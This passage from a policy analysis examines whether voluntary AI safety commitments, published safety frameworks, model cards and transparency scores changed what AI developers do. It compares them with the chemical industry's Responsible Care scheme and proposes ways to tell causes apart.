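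The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues counted actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it already did. For example, OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. But the first group included most of the leading developers, which had more reason to test their models anyway.

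### Who published a safety framework

The promises companies made in Seoul are easier to check, because one of them was to publish a document. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came out on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, and four more had joined by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company promises to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain what it will do if a model reaches one. The company agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

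The 200-person coding company could set its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. If a new model had that ability and testers kept getting around its safeguards, the company would have to hold it back. But each signatory chooses its own thresholds, so a company could set one so high that no model would reach it for years.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Three published their first versions before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit began. *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates Naver's framework to 2024 and those of Amazon, Cohere and G42 to 2025. The companies had agreed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several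 frameworks appeared in the weeks around it. This timing is some of the better evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did, at least on paper, because so many would probably not have published in the same month otherwise.

The other eight signatories had still not published a framework in November 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are on neither of the paper's lists. There were still only 12 published frameworks in September 2026.

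Developers had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so by late April 2024. British testers had examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2024, so some of the failure to provide access was delay rather than refusal.

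### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Frameworks score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than "we may consider".

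The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so competitors had already found many of the stronger commitments practical.

Companies got some of their lowest marks for the practices that matter most for finding vulnerabilities. No company scored more than 10 per cent on committing to search for kinds of risk it had not already listed, for example through open-ended red-teaming. Ten of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on letting outsiders repeat the tests of their safeguards. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Seven scored 10 per cent or less on stating how often they would test, although this is easy to state. Naver, for example, says it tests every three months, or sooner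 if a model's performance increases sixfold.

Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies' documents contain, not what the companies do, and deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. A score of 18 per cent therefore does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its promises. A careful company with a vague document would score worse than a careless one with a detailed document. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third.

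Companies also revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision. The accounts did not mention 30 per cent of the important changes. The figure is 64 per cent if it includes changes where the account mentioned the subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Readers were also less likely to learn of a weakened commitment than of a strengthened one.

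For example, suppose the coding company replaced "outside specialists will attack every major model" with "we may consult outside specialists". If it announced only that it had "updated our approach to external testing", the change would count as silent under the stricter standard but not the looser one. If it announced only new office security rules, the change would count as silent under both.

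The 75 per cent figure warrants some caution. The study counts a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect, even if it became stronger in another. Anthropic's AI model Claude did the first round of coding, and Anthropic's own frameworks are among those studied. Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and repeated runs gave mostly the same results, but no second person coded the changes independently. The figure also gives a minor change in wording the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop development.

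According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped important pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes much of this to competition, because once one laboratory lowers its standards, the others face pressure to do the same.

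A company may have a good reason to change a commitment, such as learning that a test does not work. Outsiders can judge the reason only if they know about the change. California requires large developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks but, as Zhu points out, does not require them to list those changes. A company can therefore justify a revised framework without mentioning every promise it removed.

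### Two disputes about model cards

In 2025, Google and xAI each released a leading model without a model card, the developer's summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, describing that version as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The breach is less clear than they suggested, because Google had agreed in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which it could have done without publishing anything at the time. Its 2023 promise to report publicly on its models had no deadline, but that promise is worth very little if a company can avoid it by calling a public release experimental. A model card is most useful to people deciding whether to use a new model or where to test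 it, and they had to wait about three weeks for this one.

The xAI case is worse. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although its draft framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that the draft set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber attacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the limits. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it does show that a company's own limits do little to restrain it if it can change them after seeing the results.

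### Transparency scores and safety grades

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a repeated survey of the industry, can help show whether companies are becoming more open as guidance accumulates. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

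Much of this movement comes from how the researchers ran the survey. In 2023 they collected what was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and both changes partly explain why the average fell.

The new method explains only part of the decline, because some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Companies still tended to publish the results of safety tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

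The 2024 round also gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. A named group asked particular companies particular questions, and previously unpublished information came out. It is much easier to attribute that disclosure to the request than to attribute a company's general testing programme to a guideline that anyone could read.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June.

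| Company | Overall grade | Grade for risk assessment | Overall change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | None |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Up |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | F | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | None |
| xAI | F | D- | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Down |
| Mistral | F | F | New to the index |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to finding vulnerabilities. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift studies, outside testing before release and bounties. OpenAI led this category because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers.

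These grades are expert opinions. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Companies also get credit in the index for things that have little to do with testing. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

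Another indicator in the index tracks reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In these reports, companies describe how they manage risks. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the reporting system, published a comparison of their answers in September 2025. The reports follow a common format, which the White House commitments lacked, and this makes companies easier to compare. But companies write the reports themselves, so submitting one is evidence of openness rather than of good testing.

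Surveys of how many companies use NIST's frameworks would have a similar weakness, because companies that follow the AI Risk Management Framework can do very different amounts of testing. A useful survey would have to cover what each company changed after adopting the framework.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory AI policies work better. None of the scores and grades above compares companies that accepted some guidance with similar companies that did not. Researchers have made that comparison for an older voluntary scheme in another industry.

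The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American chemical trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed after several disasters, above all the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Companies graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

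King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the scheme took effect.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured how far each facility was above or below that. This let them compare a large paint factory with other paint factories instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

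They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the gap was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to be members, which fits the suspicion that some joined to protect themselves from criticism.

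The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the scheme would have looked like a success without a comparison group. Suppose members had gone from 100 units of pollution to 60, and non-members from 100 to 50. A study of members alone would find a 40 per cent reduction and might attribute all of it to the scheme. The studies of AI companies' promises described above all lack a comparison group, so they can't show how much of any change the promises caused.

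The result on Responsible Care is not conclusive. King and Lenox acknowledge that their models explain only a small part of the differences between companies, and that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The scheme may also have helped indirectly, since non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to them. Comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit.

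### How far the comparison holds

AI developers' promises resemble Responsible Care in that they mostly describe procedures rather than results, companies largely report on themselves, and a scandal at one company can damage the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists the problems such schemes tend to have: poor performers join to avoid scrutiny, members do less than they promised, and some companies benefit from the improved reputation without contributing to it.

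Attracting the worse performers does not seem to have been the main problem with voluntary commitments in AI. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored better than those that signed later, whereas Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters. A simple comparison of AI companies can therefore mislead, because if careful companies sign first, the commitments will appear to work even if they change nothing.

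There are also far fewer AI developers than the roughly 1,500 companies King and Lenox studied. Only a few dozen organisations build leading foundation models, and most of the well-known ones have signed some voluntary commitment, so it is hard to find a comparison group. But a small group can watch its members more closely. The American nuclear industry had few companies when it set up its own safety institute after the accident at Three Mile Island, and King and Lenox cite research that judged the institute highly successful. The institute also had a government regulator behind it, however, which inspected a plant after one of the institute's warnings and ordered the plant to shut down.

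Since 2025, AI developers have been moving towards the nuclear arrangement, as the EU's code and California's SB 53 now back some of their promises. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective schemes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. The outside auditors in the September accord could do some of that checking if they have enough access and companies cannot replace them for being strict.

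The biggest difference is what researchers can measure. The law required chemical factories to report their emissions every year. AI models have no equivalent figure, such as how often the same set of secret attacks succeeds against each one. Researchers therefore count companies' documents and promises instead of measuring results.

### Four explanations for the same practice

Suppose that in September 2025 the coding company starts hiring outside specialists to attack its models. Anyone who sees only this exercise cannot tell which of several possible reasons mattered. NIST had recommended red-teaming in January, the EU's testing duties took effect in August, and a hospital that wants to buy the model has asked who tested it. The company's head of security may also have been planning the exercise for two years.

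| Explanation | What one would expect to see | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance caused the practice | Companies change soon after the guidance appears and adopt details peculiar to it | Several companies published their first safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline |
| The guidance copied the practice | Leading companies were already doing it | OpenAI had a bounty for security flaws three months before companies promised the White House to offer bounties |
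| Customers or rivals demanded it | It spreads where buyers ask for it, including among companies that made no promise | All 16 White House signatories report what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Companies expected a law | Changes cluster around legal deadlines and follow the wording of the law | Anthropic promised a list of changes, with reasons, within 30 days of an important update to one of its frameworks |

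The last case is unusually clear because Zhu found that Anthropic's promise follows the wording of California's law almost exactly. The Future of Life Institute also observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. Deadlines can explain when companies acted, but a company that needed a framework by August might still have taken its contents from voluntary guidance, because the law left most of the details open.

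In some areas, customer demand may explain more of what companies do than the guidance does. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to the public, and the three highest scorers all sold mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency, yet Wang and colleagues gave it no points for red-teaming or for rewarding outside reports. This could be because its customers ask where the training data came from but rarely ask about red-teaming.

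The effect of the Seoul summit commitments differed from company to company. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the summit, so the commitments partly copied what they were already doing. The commitments then probably led other companies to write their own frameworks.

Outsiders' influence is clearest where they made a specific request or reported a specific finding. OpenAI widened its protection for researchers after reading an early draft of the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic fixed flaws that government testers had reported to them. These changes came soon after the request or report. General guidance can rarely be linked to a particular change, so its influence is harder to prove, but it may still have some.

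### Evidence that could separate them

Dated internal records would best show why the coding company planned outside red-teaming. If the plan existed before NIST's draft, the draft did not cause it, although it might have made the plan easier to fund. Emails about the hospital contract or legal advice on the EU's rules would point to other causes. Companies rarely publish such records, but regulators and courts can sometimes obtain them.

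Distinctive details are the next best evidence of the guidance's influence. Many companies would think of red-teaming on their own, but far fewer would think to give their testers extra access to make up for having less time than real attackers, as NIST's draft recommends. A company that adopted that practice soon after January 2025, and described it in similar terms, probably got it from NIST.

Researchers can also look at what happens when guidance becomes weaker. In its second draft, NIST dropped its advice to set risk thresholds and to rely on independent experts. If companies that cite the guideline then dropped those practices but kept others that NIST still recommended, that would suggest they had been following it. Zhu's collection of old and new frameworks would be a good place to start.

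To test the effect of a law, researchers could compare companies just above and just below its thresholds, before and after it passed. The small number of developers is a serious obstacle. Suppose four of six companies covered by SB 53 begin outside testing, compared with one of six that are not covered. If the law made no difference and any five of the 12 companies were equally likely to have begun, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the law's favour about 12 per cent of the time. Companies below the threshold might also start testing because they expect to grow or their customers have come to expect it, so a small gap would not prove that the law had failed.

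An experiment would give a firmer answer for smaller companies. NIST could offer practical help with a new guideline to 100 businesses that build products on foundation models, with 50 chosen at random to receive it immediately and the rest a year later. At the end of the first year, testers who did not know which companies had received help would run the same secret attacks on all 100 products. If attacks succeeded 10 per cent of the time in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, and the gap was too large to be chance, the help probably worked. The second group could still read the guideline on NIST's website, so the experiment would measure the effect of the help, not of publishing the guideline.
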